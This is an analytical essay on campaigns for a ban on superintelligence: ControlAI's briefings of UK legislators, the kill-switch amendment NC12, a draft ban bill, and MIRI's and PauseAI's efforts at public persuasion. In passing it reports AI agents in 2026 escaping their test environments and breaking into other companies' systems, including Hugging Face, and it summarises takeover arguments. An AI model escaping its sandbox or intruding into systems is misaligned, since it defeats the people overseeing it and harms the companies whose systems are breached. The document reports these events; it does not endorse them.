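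Staw called this escalation of commitment. One explanation is self-justification, in which people escalate partly because they do not want to admit that they wasted the earlier resources (Brockner, 1992). In *The Escalation of Commitment To a Course of Action*, Staw (1981) added that the process can reinforce itself, because a larger commitment often offers some chance of recovering the loss.

The evidence for escalation is less solid than the fame of Staw's experiment suggests. Sleesman (2012) introduced a meta-analysis by calling escalation one of the most robust decision errors in the study of organisations. But *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in FORRT's replication database, lists two later attempts to replicate the experiment, one with mixed results and one that failed. Persistence can also be correct. Northcraft (1986) notes that when most of a project's cost comes at the start,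 a small final payment can bring a large return, even if the project never recovers everything spent on it. So persistence after a setback does not prove that a group is fooling itself.

Organisations can also keep going by quietly changing what they are trying to do. Sociologists call this goal displacement, and the encyclopedia entry *goals-displacement* traces the idea to Robert Michels's study of the German Social Democratic Party. Merton (1957), in *Social Theory and Social Structure*, explained how it happens in bureaucracies. Officials have to follow rules reliably, so the organisation teaches them to value the rules, and in time "an instrumental value becomes a terminal value". His example was Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew Richard Byrd over the South Pole. American officials held up Balchen's citizenship because his time in Antarctica, on an American expedition, had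 interrupted the required five years of continuous residence in the United States.

Merton was writing about officials with jobs for life, and ControlAI had fewer than 15 staff, but a numerical target can play the same role as the rules he described. Miotti and colleagues write that their measures are so clear that a new graduate can be told to "make it go up", with no danger of employees fooling themselves about their progress. Employees can indeed see whether the number is rising, but a new graduate is badly placed to judge whether more signatures bring a ban any closer. To their credit, Miotti and colleagues later added a harder measure, which counts the public statements, spoken or written, in which legislators they have briefed explicitly mention AI extinction risk or preventing superintelligence.

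Miotti also said in a discussion of the budget plan that it would be "a completely fine outcome" if ControlAI wound down after winning a ban. This is some evidence that he does not value the organisation for its own sake. A statement of when ControlAI would wind down or change its method after losing would be stronger evidence.

### Four questions

This research suggests four things to ask about any organisation that has changed its route.

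1. Does the new route still reach the actor whose decision is needed? The nuclear campaigners and the Argentine groups both went to institutions with power over their target.
2. Did the group say in advance what would count as failure? Someone who sets the mark only after seeing the results can always set it low enough.
3. Does it measure outcomes or only outputs? Briefings and signatures are outputs, things a campaign produces. An outcome is a change in law, policy or AI development.
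4. Would it have chosen this route had the old one stayed open? If so, the group was not retreating. If not, the route is second best, and the group owes an explanation of why it can still work.

It also helps if the answer comes from someone who did not choose the route. In *An empirical test of Staw and Ross*, Dunegan, Barton and Duchon (1989) examined this advice in a working organisation and found support for it under some conditions.

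Suppose an association of small-boat fishermen wants to end trawling in a bay, but only the fisheries minister can close it. A new minister refuses to meet them. They turn to the 40 towns along the coast, and after two years 30 town councils have passed motions supporting them.

The motions don't bind anyone, including the minister. But the towns own the harbours, and a trawler that cannot land its catch has no reason to fish in the bay. In the second year the association also starts asking for harbour bans, and three towns agree. This is the first time its route reaches anyone who can stop a trawler. The three bans are outcomes, whereas the 30 motions are only outputs, but the effect is modest because trawling in the bay has fallen by only 4%.

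The association had planned to spend those two years lobbying the previous minister, so the councils were its second choice. That does not count against it, because the harbours offered a real way to affect the trawlers. More importantly, the association promised in its launch leaflet to go to court if fewer than five harbours had closed within two years. The plan has failed by that standard. If the association now sues, it made a sound change of route that did not work, but if it announces that its real aim was always to show how the coast feels, it is avoiding the failure.

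### When soundness and avoidance look the same

Some strategies can produce no results for years and still be right. Da Rui and Fournes argue that political change tends to come through sudden openings, and that a movement must already exist to use them. They borrow the phrase "moment of the whirlwind" from the activists Mark and Paul Engler to describe a surge of public participation that briefly makes a previously impossible demand achievable.

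Two groups could each spend five years acting on this theory, recruiting thousands of members and training them to write to politicians, without changing a law. Both could reasonably say that they cannot set a deadline because nobody can predict when an opening will come. One might be preparing for that opening and willing to change course if it saw good evidence against its theory, while the other would carry on whatever happened. Their publications, budgets and results could still be identical, and the four questions would have the same answers for both.

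Hindsight would not help tell them apart either, because both would look farsighted if the opening came and like escalation if it never did. In a summary of Staw's 1981 article, Tahmisoglu and Ganzetti take this to be its main question: whether commitment really leads people into error, or whether observers just apply the label to decisions that turned out badly.

Smaller openings can partly test the theory. A frightening accident or a leaked document should gain a prepared movement something it could not get before, such as a vote for its bill from a legislator whose party opposes it. A group can write down what it expects from the next such event before it happens. If several pass and politicians do no more than they would have done anyway, the theory has lost support, even though a larger opening might still come. Da Rui and Fournes say they regard a pause as an instrument and would back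 a better one if it appeared. That promise would be much easier to believe if they also named the events that would persuade them the present one had failed.

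## Briefing legislators one by one: ControlAI in the UK Parliament

ControlAI has run its Direct Institutional Plan (DIP) longest in Britain. The plan assumes that most legislators have never heard that superintelligence could cause human extinction, and that few of those who fail to act have considered the danger and rejected it. If so, a plain explanation can win many of them over.

### Why ControlAI expects briefings to work

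The claim that legislators had not heard of the risk is the easiest to believe. By spring 2026 ControlAI's staff had held more than 300 meetings with lawmakers in several countries. They report that no one had ever explained extinction risk to most of these lawmakers, and that most did not know the heads of the leading laboratories had signed a statement about it in 2023. This is ControlAI's own account, but it fits the public record. When the campaign began, according to lgonza, only one sitting legislator anywhere, the US congressman Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on extinction risk from AI.

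ControlAI blames people inside the field for this ignorance. One of its examples is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential paper that Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, wrote with Paul Christiano and others. It treats accidents as a purely technical matter and never mentions extinction, although ControlAI points out that both men had discussed that risk at length in less public places. Another example is Sam Altman of OpenAI, who once called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. When a US senator asked whether he had meant the threat to jobs, Altman talked about employment and did not correct him.

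Gabriel Alfour, who helped write ControlAI's budget plan, developed this complaint in an essay about a "spectre" that he believes haunts the AI safety community. He means whatever draws people who fear extinction into work where they don't have to say so. He thinks they worry about persuading politicians and sounding respectable, when the actual obstacle is that nobody has told the politicians about the risk in person. ControlAI tries to keep its own staff from being drawn away by treating time they spend on job losses, AI ethics or autonomous weapons as a failure.

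Alfour's diagnosis is harder to test than it looks, because legislators who would agree after a briefing know as little beforehand as those who would be indifferent. Only briefing them shows who will agree, so the most important number in the campaign is the share of legislators persuaded after a meeting.

### From a cold email to a signature

ControlAI borrowed its method from sales. Staff write to parliamentarians they have never met, brief those who reply, and ask them to sign a statement. They then encourage signatories to speak publicly about the risk and finally to take action in Parliament, such as tabling an amendment.

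By 5 May 2026 the campaign had 125 signatories and had held more than 160 meetings, according to lgonza. Ninety-three signatories sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish legislatures. About three of ControlAI's 9 to 15 employees did this work. If the campaign began in December 2024, it recruited about 94 legislators a year, or 31 for each of those three employees. If it began in November 2024, when ControlAI says it started systematic briefings, the figures fall to about 83 and 28.

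About 48.5% of the politicians who met ControlAI without already supporting it went on to sign. This rate excludes anyone who signed by email or before the meeting started, so it does not count those signatures as results of the meetings. More than 40 of the 125 signatories must have signed without being persuaded in a meeting, because even if all 160 meetings had been with different politicians who did not already support ControlAI, 48.5% of them would be only 78 people. ControlAI's British subscribers sent over 10,000 emails, which brought in perhaps five to ten signatures.

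A success rate of nearly half is still high for people who arrive without an introduction, and it is good evidence against the fear that politicians would laugh at the subject. It is weaker evidence about Parliament as a whole, because MPs who agree to spend half an hour on human extinction are probably more open to the idea than those who ignore the email. The roughly 46 MPs who had signed by May made up only 7% of the Commons.

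### What the signatories agreed to

The statement asks the government to keep its promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", but does not ask for a ban. Its signatories also agree that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". Extinction comes up only in the opening sentence, which reports that Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads have called preventing it a priority. An MP who thinks extinction is far-fetched and wants nothing stronger than a licensing scheme could still sign.

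This is a sensible way to recruit people, but it makes a signature poor evidence that the signer accepts ControlAI's argument. Public declarations are better evidence. When ControlAI had about 120 British supporters, it had counted 21 occasions when a legislator it had briefed spoke or wrote explicitly about extinction risk or preventing superintelligence. Even if each declaration came from a different legislator, that is only about one for every six supporters.

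ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* listed about 120 supporters in May, including a former minister for AI, Viscount Camrose, and the bishops of Oxford and Hereford. The best later indication of support is a letter of 11 September 2026 that, unlike the statement, asked for a ban. Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers signed it, among them 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. Fewer people therefore signed the letter than had signed the milder statement by May. The two groups overlap, but some people, such as the broadcaster and peer Floella Benjamin, signed the letter and were not on the list in May.

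That is a better result than a sceptic would have predicted from the statement's vague wording. But it came after a summer in which AI agents broke out of their test environments and into other companies' systems, so some signatories may have needed less persuading than they would have a year earlier.

### The comparison with eight other campaigns

To judge whether 125 signatures in sixteen months is a lot, lgonza compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns, chosen for their variety in method, size and political setting. After comparing how fast each recruited supporters, how many staff it had and what advantages it started with, lgonza concluded that ControlAI recruited at or near the fastest rate, with fewer resources than any comparable campaign.

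The authors disclose a conflict of interest. They belong to Torchbearer Community, which ControlAI staff helped to found, and ControlAI supplied some of the data and had the chance to comment on the draft. They end by recommending that people give ControlAI more money. Still, the figures are detailed enough for readers to draw their own conclusions.

| Campaign | Supporters | Period | Average per year | What supporters did |
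|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 118 | Signed a Commons motion for a climate law |
| ControlAI | 125 parliamentarians | 16 months | 94 | Signed a statement asking for AI regulation |
| People's Pledge | 87 MPs | 12 months | 87 | Backed a referendum on EU membership |
| Zero Hour | 246 parliamentarians | 5.5 years | 45 | Backed a climate and nature bill |
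| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | About 50 | 3 years | 17 | Signed open letters against net zero policies |
| Conservative Environment Network | Over 130 MPs at its peak | 15 years | 9 | Joined a network with broad principles |
| Results UK | Over 375 parliamentarians | 40 years | 9 | Joined all-party groups |
| Palestine Solidarity Campaign | 1,152 local councillors | 2 months | Not comparable | Signed a pledge online |
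| Greenpeace's Climate Vote | 223,737 voters | 12 months | Not comparable | Pledged their votes |

Comparing yearly averages favors the younger campaign. Any campaign recruits the most willing people first and then slows down, so an average over 40 years is bound to be lower than one over 16 months. Comparing the first 16 months of each would be fairer.

ControlAI also looks slower if one counts only MPs, who decide what becomes law. It won over about 35 a year, against 87 for the People's Pledge and 118 for the Big Ask. But the People's Pledge had big advantages. A poll before its launch put public support for a referendum at 61%, and Boris Johnson signed within ten days of the launch.

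lgonza treats the novelty of ControlAI's subject as a handicap, because no MP had already heard of it from voters or colleagues. Novelty probably helped as well. In 2025 no party had a firm line on superintelligence and no newspaper was attacking people who worried about it, so an MP could sign at almost no cost. Signing a letter against net zero, or for a referendum that one's own party leadership opposed, took more nerve.

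The comparison is more useful for what happened after the signatures. The Climate Change Bill appeared in the Queen's Speech 18 months after the Big Ask began, and became law two years later. The Big Ask had persuaded about 200,000 people to write to their MPs and brought more than 100 organisations into its coalition. PauseAI thinks briefings cannot replace this kind of pressure. Zero Hour has the support of nearly twice as many parliamentarians as ControlAI, but has not got its bill passed in more than five years. This evidence suggests that a long list of supporters helps somewhat in changing the law but does not guarantee success.

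### Legislators and ministers

ControlAI needs the executive's support to secure a halt, but in Britain the executive mostly hears from the industry. Between October 2024 and December 2025, ministers across all departments held at least 530 AI-related meetings with AI companies and their allies and about one with ControlAI, by lgonza's count from official disclosures. The science department, which is responsible for AI policy, held 314 of the industry meetings, about five a week, and none with ControlAI. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings there, more than the 28 held with everyone outside the industry combined.

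These figures do not show that the companies got the policies they wanted. Ministers meet companies about investment and public services as well as regulation, and ControlAI focuses on backbenchers rather than ministers. ControlAI also has some access to the government, having briefed the prime minister's office and given it a full draft bill.

But the imbalance matters more in Britain than it would in the United States. A British government normally has a majority in the Commons and controls most of its timetable, so one minister who decides to introduce a bill can do more than a hundred backbenchers who have signed a statement. ControlAI has since used the same approach with Congress, where the executive is even harder to reach through the legislature.

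### The Lords debates and the "kill switch"

In January 2026 the House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence and extinction risk. ControlAI says it helped bring them about, and believes it is the first organisation to have prompted a major country's parliament to debate prohibiting superintelligence. Such debates put a minister's answer on the record but don't oblige the government to act. The Commons took longer, and in November *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) reported that Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP and one of ControlAI's earliest-listed supporters, would open a debate there.

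In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, sought a measure with legal force by tabling an amendment, NC12, to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. ControlAI helped him draft it. Attaching a measure to a government bill is a good tactic because the bill will almost certainly pass. Eight of Sobel's eleven co-sponsors were on ControlAI's list of supporters.

Under UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), ministers could make regulations giving the Secretary of State "last-resort powers" to order the shutdown of a data centre or of AI systems that it runs. The Secretary of State would need reasonable grounds to believe three things:

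- something had compromised the security or operation of an important network or information system;
- an AI system had caused this or contributed to it;
- the result posed a catastrophic risk, meaning a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure, significant damage to national security or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

Data centres would have to install the equipment needed for a shutdown and hold regular drills, and failing to do so would be a crime. The minister would have to explain any shutdown to Parliament within seven days, and the operator could ask the High Court to cancel the order or award compensation. Every six months the government would also report on what might cause such an emergency, including "superintelligent AI". The clause defines this as AI that can compromise national security on its own, escape human oversight and upset international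 stability. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* says this could be the first definition of superintelligence in law.

NC12 would not have been a halt, since companies could have trained whatever they liked until something went wrong. The power also might not have covered an unreleased model that escaped during testing, because the AI system behind the emergency had to be one that its owner had made available to many people in Britain or to essential services. Something close to this happened in July 2026, when models that OpenAI was testing got out and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

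MPs debated NC12 alongside other new clauses on 16 June, according to Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) shows that the Commons finished with the bill that day and the Lords received it the next. The bill evidently went to the Lords without the clause, because in July Sobel urged peers in a PoliticsHome article to take the clause forward. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat who had also signed ControlAI's statement, then proposed a similar power in the Lords. He called it a "vital safety net", according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*.

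The government rejected the idea. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* adds that a kill switch could work only if countries agreed on when and how to use it. That is true of a system that has copied itself abroad, but without such an agreement a government could still usefully turn off a British data centre running a system that was attacking British hospitals.

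### The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill

On 8 September 2026, Sobel introduced a bill that would impose the ban in Britain. ControlAI wrote it with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*.

The bill defines superintelligence as any AI system that can seriously damage British security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities". The definition does not depend on how the system compares with a person at most cognitive tasks. It might therefore include a narrow system that was extraordinarily good at breaking into government networks but exclude one that outperformed every scientist in Britain, if nobody could show that the second system threatened the authorities. Lawyers would find this definition easier to argue about than general intelligence, but a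 prosecutor would still have to prove a system's capabilities, ideally before it used them.

Nobody could legally develop, deploy or operate such a system in the UK, and Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that offenders could face large fines or prison. The government would also have to seek an international agreement aimed at a global ban.

Because a ban on superintelligence alone might come too late, the government would also monitor and restrict its "precursors", which Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) describes as the resources and inputs that someone could use to develop it. ControlAI treats precursors more leniently than superintelligence because many have other uses. Its *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* argues that a country should ban superintelligence even if no other country does, but that closing its own data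 centres would amount to "unilateral disarmament". In practice, how much of the AI industry the bill affected would depend on the restrictions on precursors, the part over which ministers would have most discretion.

Sobel presented the bill to MPs mainly as a matter of security and sovereignty. He described superintelligence as a rogue power inside British data centres and told his colleagues that "we need to take back control", the slogan of the campaign to leave the European Union. This was shrewd, but it fits poorly with ControlAI's theory that people must understand the risk of extinction in particular, or they will settle for half-measures. Someone who supports the bill because of cyberattacks on infrastructure could reasonably be satisfied with better cyber defences.

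### Why the bill is unlikely to pass

Private members' bills, which MPs introduce without the government, seldom become law. The Commons sets aside about thirteen Fridays for them in a session, and the 20 MPs who win a ballot get first claim on that time. Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, under which an MP makes a short speech and the bill then joins the queue behind the ballot winners' bills. If the House does not reach a bill before the end of business, a single MP can block it by calling "Object". If a bill is debated, opponents can keep talking until time runs out unless at least 100 MPs vote to end the debate. Fewer than 50 MPs had signed ControlAI's statement in May.

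The Commons scheduled the second reading for Friday 13 November. By then the government had already said that it would not support the bill. The government's position decides whether most bills of this kind pass, because ministers can make time for a bill or have their whips block it.

If the bill did pass, it would directly affect at least one leading laboratory, Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. But Google could move the work to California, so the duty to seek an international agreement might matter more than the domestic ban.

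### How the government's position has moved

When the campaign passed 100 signatories in December 2025, the science department told The Epoch Times that existing rules already covered AI. In July 2026, when peers asked about AI legislation, the minister pointed to a "regulation for growth Bill" (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). By the day Sobel introduced his bill, the government had softened its reply a little. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government would not back the ban but was "exploring" narrower measures against risks to national security.

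In November a Commons committee went much further than the government had. It asked for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session of Parliament and a new regulator with the power to pause high-risk training, according to Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The proposal falls short of a ban on superintelligence, but ControlAI has wanted a regulator with that power since *A Narrow Path*. Such a regulator would also be more useful for a halt than NC12, because it could act before an emergency.

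On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told senior MPs that the world was at a tipping point. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reported that he was worried about AI that improves itself without human direction, and that the government's AI Security Institute had warned him that AI's capabilities might grow faster than people's ability to control them. He announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and promised to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact".

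10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four "guardrails" for that agreement. Humans should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should be open about risks and report incidents; independent experts should be able to check their work; and AI should serve good ends and stay out of the hands of bad actors. None of these is a prohibition. The letter of 11 September had asked Burnham to use the same presidency to pursue a treaty. He adopted the signatories' venue and their concern about control, but not their remedy. This is hardly a win by ControlAI's own standard, since Miotti had argued that same month, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, that merely slowing down "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat at hand".

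### What $50 million a year is supposed to buy

ControlAI estimates the chance of a ban at 10% with $50 million a year and about 30% with $500 million.

With $50 million, ControlAI could employ about 18 people to brief Congress, enough to meet every member within three to six months. It could also more than triple its work in Britain and match its current British effort in each of the other G7 countries. About $16 million would go to advertising. At $9 per thousand views, a typical price on YouTube, that would buy about 1.8 billion views. Prices range from about $3 to $23, so the total could be between 0.7 billion and 5.3 billion.

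These sums show how many meetings and adverts the money would buy. The 10% does not follow from them. It is mostly a gut feeling about six things that would all have to go right:

1. ControlAI keeps a good internal culture while it grows very fast.
2. Its lower estimates of what money buys, such as views per dollar, turn out to be correct.
3. Its approach works at this scale, and it can keep raising as much money if a ban takes longer than a year.
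4. Extinction risk becomes one of the ten most prominent issues in the United States and two or three other major countries.
5. Governments that support a ban act on the right understanding of the risk and do not get distracted.
6. The major powers, including the United States and China, join a ban and try to enforce it, or else the countries that do join can deter everyone who stays out.

All six must happen, so their probabilities must average about 68% for the combined chance to reach 10%. Suppose that ControlAI is 90% likely to meet each of the first three, which mostly concern its own organisation and forecasts. The last three must then average about 52%. That is optimistic, because few causes become a top-ten issue in four large countries, and most students of arms control would put the chance that the US and China then agree on a ban, or that others could deter them, below 50%. If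 the last three had a 25% chance each, the combined chance would be about 1%.

One critic told ControlAI that it was enormously overestimating its chances, and asked whether it had a forecasting record that would justify trusting the figure. If not, the critic added, it should start one now. This is good advice, and ControlAI could follow it in Britain with little effort by publishing its odds that a specific bill will get government support by a given date.

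A donor who shares ControlAI's view of extinction might reasonably also pay $50 million for a 1% chance. The overestimate matters more when the donor is choosing between ControlAI and another campaign whose leaders claim more modest odds.

### Ignorance or conflicting interests

The hardest objection to the DIP would apply at any budget. Another critic argued that telling powerful people about the danger of AI had already been tried, with disastrous results. Elon Musk responded to his worry about extinction by helping to start OpenAI. AI increases the power of whoever controls it, so teaching politicians about its dangers also teaches them how much power it offers. On this view, a briefing might persuade a government to build superweapons rather than ban them, and the only safe thing to rely on is a mass movement that can overrule people at the top.

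ControlAI has two replies. First, superintelligence would not give its makers power, because they would lose control of it and probably die with everyone else, so a leader who understands this has no selfish reason to build it. Second, OpenAI and Anthropic are misleading examples, because Altman and Amodei were continuing their existing work, Altman as an entrepreneur starting a company and Amodei as an AI researcher. Democratic decisions involve many more people, which should favour caution if those people are well informed.

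The argument from inertia helps ControlAI less than the group supposes. If people mostly keep doing their jobs after hearing bad news, a minister whose job is to produce economic growth will keep pursuing it. British ministers have a large incentive to do so. The same committee that wants a regulator able to pause training calculated that AI could make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years.

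ControlAI argues more convincingly that nobody benefits from a machine that kills its makers. But this removes the conflict of interest only for people who are nearly certain that superintelligence would be uncontrollable. A minister who puts the chance of disaster at 5% and otherwise expects great wealth still has a conflict, as does one who accepts that nobody should ever build superintelligence but wants British companies to build everything just short of it.

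A third participant in the same discussion offered two reasons why the friendly reception that campaigners report might not change policy. If individual politicians turn out to be more sensible than expected but policy is as bad as before, then the process that turns their views into policy must be worse than expected. Politicians may also be good at sounding sympathetic to whoever is in the room, including people who believe the opposite, without changing what they do. The British case is consistent with this, since nearly half of the legislators ControlAI briefs go on to sign, but the government has still declined both the kill switch and the ban.

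In his November speech, Burnham publicly repeated a warning he had heard from his own experts and the heads of two laboratories, that AI may escape human control. A lack of warning therefore no longer explains why he does not support a ban. ControlAI could fairly reply that he has not yet accepted that the result might be extinction, or that governments need time to act on what they have just learned. But if he has made several more such speeches by the time he chairs the G20 meeting due in November 2027, and still wants only guardrails, ControlAI will find it hard to keep blaming ignorance.

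## Persuading the public and organising voters

PauseAI and ControlAI differ on why a minister might repeat the warnings about superintelligence and still refuse to ban it. PauseAI's explanation is that the minister knows enough but expects no voter to punish inaction. Halt advocates have tried to change this in two ways, which the phrase "mass persuasion" does not distinguish. They have used books, films, statements and online video to change what millions of people believe, and they have tried to organise the few who will write to politicians, visit their offices and march. MIRI has concentrated on changing beliefs, and PauseAI on organising.

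Persuading the public does not automatically organise voters. When a volunteer for PauseAI Australia first met a politician's staff, the staff said no constituent had ever raised AI with them. The volunteer found this implausible because surveys had found that about four-fifths of people were concerned about AI's harms. In a later reply to da Rui and Fournes, the volunteer wrote that they had since realised people can worry about something without ever contacting a politician about it.

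### MIRI's book and its readers

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out in September 2025 and became a bestseller. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that companies grow modern AI through training instead of designing it, and so cannot choose its goals. They predict that a system far more capable than people would pursue its own aims and that humanity would die, either because it was in the way or because the system used up what people need to live. The Guardian's review was largely sympathetic, while New Scientist's rejected the claim that AI would kill everyone.

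By the summer of 2026 the book was available in seven other languages, and MIRI expected German and Mandarin editions later in the year. MIRI also lists interviews and a clip of Soares that spread widely on TikTok, but gives no sales figure for the book. At the end of a public debate that included Soares, the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson declared his support for a treaty banning superintelligence.

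MIRI also promoted *The AI Doc*, a documentary about AI risk made by others, in which two MIRI staff appear. The film sold around 80,000 tickets in its first ten days, or about one for every 3,000 American adults. Its makers told MIRI that it had earned more in that time than a typical documentary does in its whole run, but MIRI conceded that the film had not reached a critical mass.

The book's best-documented effect was on Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, who came to take extinction risk seriously after reading it, according to thezvi in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*. He was already persuaded when AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. This is a success, but ControlAI tries to produce the same result with a half-hour briefing. It is much less clear whether the book changed many ordinary readers' minds, because a bestseller can easily sell mostly to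 people who already worry about its subject.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

A month after the book appeared, the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence. It asks for a ban that would last until scientists broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. The preamble defines superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". PauseAI's proposed halt would start at a level of capability far below that.

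The first signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in AI, as well as Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. More than 100,000 people had signed by the end of 2025. The list shows that people with very different politics can support a ban. But the statement does not specify an enforcer, treaty or computing threshold, so signing it required little agreement about what a government should do.

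PauseAI had circulated a similar statement and attracted far less support. A commenter who broadly favours PauseAI thought this showed its main weakness, a low reputation. People seemed to want a pause but not to be associated with an organisation called PauseAI. Fournes replied that the critic was confusing reputation with reach, since the Future of Life Institute spent $17 million in 2024. He also said that figures such as Bengio keep some distance from PauseAI to protect a position in the middle. In saying so he partly conceded the point, because a group that prominent scientists avoid has a reputation problem whatever their reasons. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, written by someone who attended the PauseAI conference, similarly describes the movement's strategy and messages as more reasonable than the writer had expected.

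Later appeals reached larger audiences but asked for less. In October 2026 a campaign called Team Human, which the Center for AI Safety supports, recruited online creators with more than 300 million combined subscribers, a total that double-counts people who follow more than one of them. The creators asked their followers to sign a call for "a global slowdown through international agreements", a much milder demand than a halt.

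*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) has a vaguer aim, keeping humans in charge of AI, but may prove more useful to a movement. ControlAI and PauseAI endorsed it with the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Progressive Democrats of America. These organisations have members, local branches and lobbying experience, which a list of individual signatures does not provide.

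### What people want and how much they care

Many people supported a ban before most of these campaigns began. In 2023, a YouGov poll for ControlAI found that 60% of the British public supported a global ban on AI smarter than humans, according to Campaign for AI Safety (2023). In January 2025, YouGov asked more than 2,000 British adults a similar question for ControlAI, and 60% again favoured outlawing such systems. Although the wording was not identical, the results suggest that fifteen months of campaigning and new models had hardly changed British opinion.

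The Future of Life Institute released a poll of 2,000 American adults with its statement in October 2025. In it, 64% said that superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5% favoured the current fast, unregulated pace. The 64% combines people who would accept superintelligence after enough safety work with people who would never accept it. Waiting for proof of safety is also an easy answer to give, since few respondents would want a company to release a dangerous system. A question that included the possible downsides of a halt, such as slower medical research or the risk that China carries on, would test support for it better.

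By autumn 2026, nearly eight in ten Americans wanted to either slow or stop AI development, according to a national poll that thezvi's article quotes from a social media post. The article also cites David Shor, a Democratic pollster, who found that 64% of voters thought it very or somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. Large majorities in both parties wanted immediate government action, even after Shor's questions reminded them of the risk from China.

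Nearly two-thirds of voters said AI might plausibly end the human race, yet Shor's respondents ranked it 22nd out of 39 issues by importance. It ranked that low even though its importance had just risen as much in one week as in the whole previous year, following the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could kill everyone. Many voters probably agreed that AI might end the human race without ever having thought much about it.

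AI ranked roughly level with crime, however, and politicians often legislate on crime, partly because police unions, prosecutors and victims' groups keep raising it with them. An issue in the middle of the list can still get politicians' attention if people organise to press them on it, and PauseAI wants to organise people to do this for AI.

### PauseAI's five conditions

Da Rui and Fournes argued in the summer of 2026 that a pause would need an international agreement, and that five conditions would have to be in place:

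1. enough visible public support that leaders gain politically by signing;
2. sufficient agreement among elites that pausing is the responsible position;
3. enough political will in several major powers to make staying out unattractive;
4. a technical and legal framework that is ready to use;
5. the capacity to turn a sudden event into political action.

Da Rui and Fournes think PauseAI can supply the first, third and fifth, and leave the others mostly to experts and policy organisations. They take this division of labour from Bill Moyer, an American activist who argued that a movement stalls unless different people fill four roles. "Citizens" make concern seem normal, "reformers" work inside institutions, "rebels" force the subject onto the agenda, and "change agents" organise the citizens. They describe ControlAI and MIRI as reformers and PauseAI as a change agent, and acknowledge that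 Moyer's scheme is a practitioner's rule of thumb.

PauseAI's claim to meet the third condition is the weakest. It has no organised presence in Asia, including China. PauseAI US is a separate organisation, so PauseAI cannot directly organise voters in the US, whose president would have to negotiate the treaty. A sympathetic reader gave this as the main reason for not donating.

Da Rui and Fournes's evidence for the first condition includes a conversation with Saskia Bricmont, a Belgian Green member of the European Parliament, at PauseAI's Brussels conference in February 2026. They give two versions of what she said. In one, she agreed with them "but could not act without public support". In the other, she agreed and asked for more public support, which is a much weaker claim. Politicians may also ask campaigners to build support as a polite way to end a meeting, so her answer does not establish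 that she would act if they succeeded.

Fournes, who once worked in finance, also argues that politicians protect their reputations the way fund managers do. A fund manager who loses money when the whole market falls keeps his clients, but one who loses money alone does not. Politicians likewise keep unusual opinions to themselves until enough respectable people share them. This explains why visible support might embolden someone like Bricmont. But ControlAI's public list of more than a hundred parliamentarians also provides that support, and a nervous MP may find colleagues more reassuring than a crowd outside.

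### What the research on movements supports

PauseAI bases its plan on research into how movements recruit people and attract political attention. Charles Tilly, a historian and sociologist, wrote that movements publicly display worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. Da Rui and Fournes use this idea to answer the objection that politicians will ignore thousands of clumsy letters. They say that professional briefers supply the argument, while the letters show that many voters care enough to write and will remember the subject at the next election.

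Tilly was mainly describing what makes something a social movement, and his account does not by itself show that such displays change policy. Ruud Wouters and Stefaan Walgrave tested the idea in a 2017 experiment with Belgian national and regional politicians. They showed each politician a television report about a demonstration, varying the four qualities between versions. The reports changed how important the politicians thought the issue was, what position they took and what they intended to do. Numbers and unity had the largest effects. This is good evidence for PauseAI's basic claim, although the experiment measured the politicians' intentions just after the broadcast, before any lobbying could affect them.

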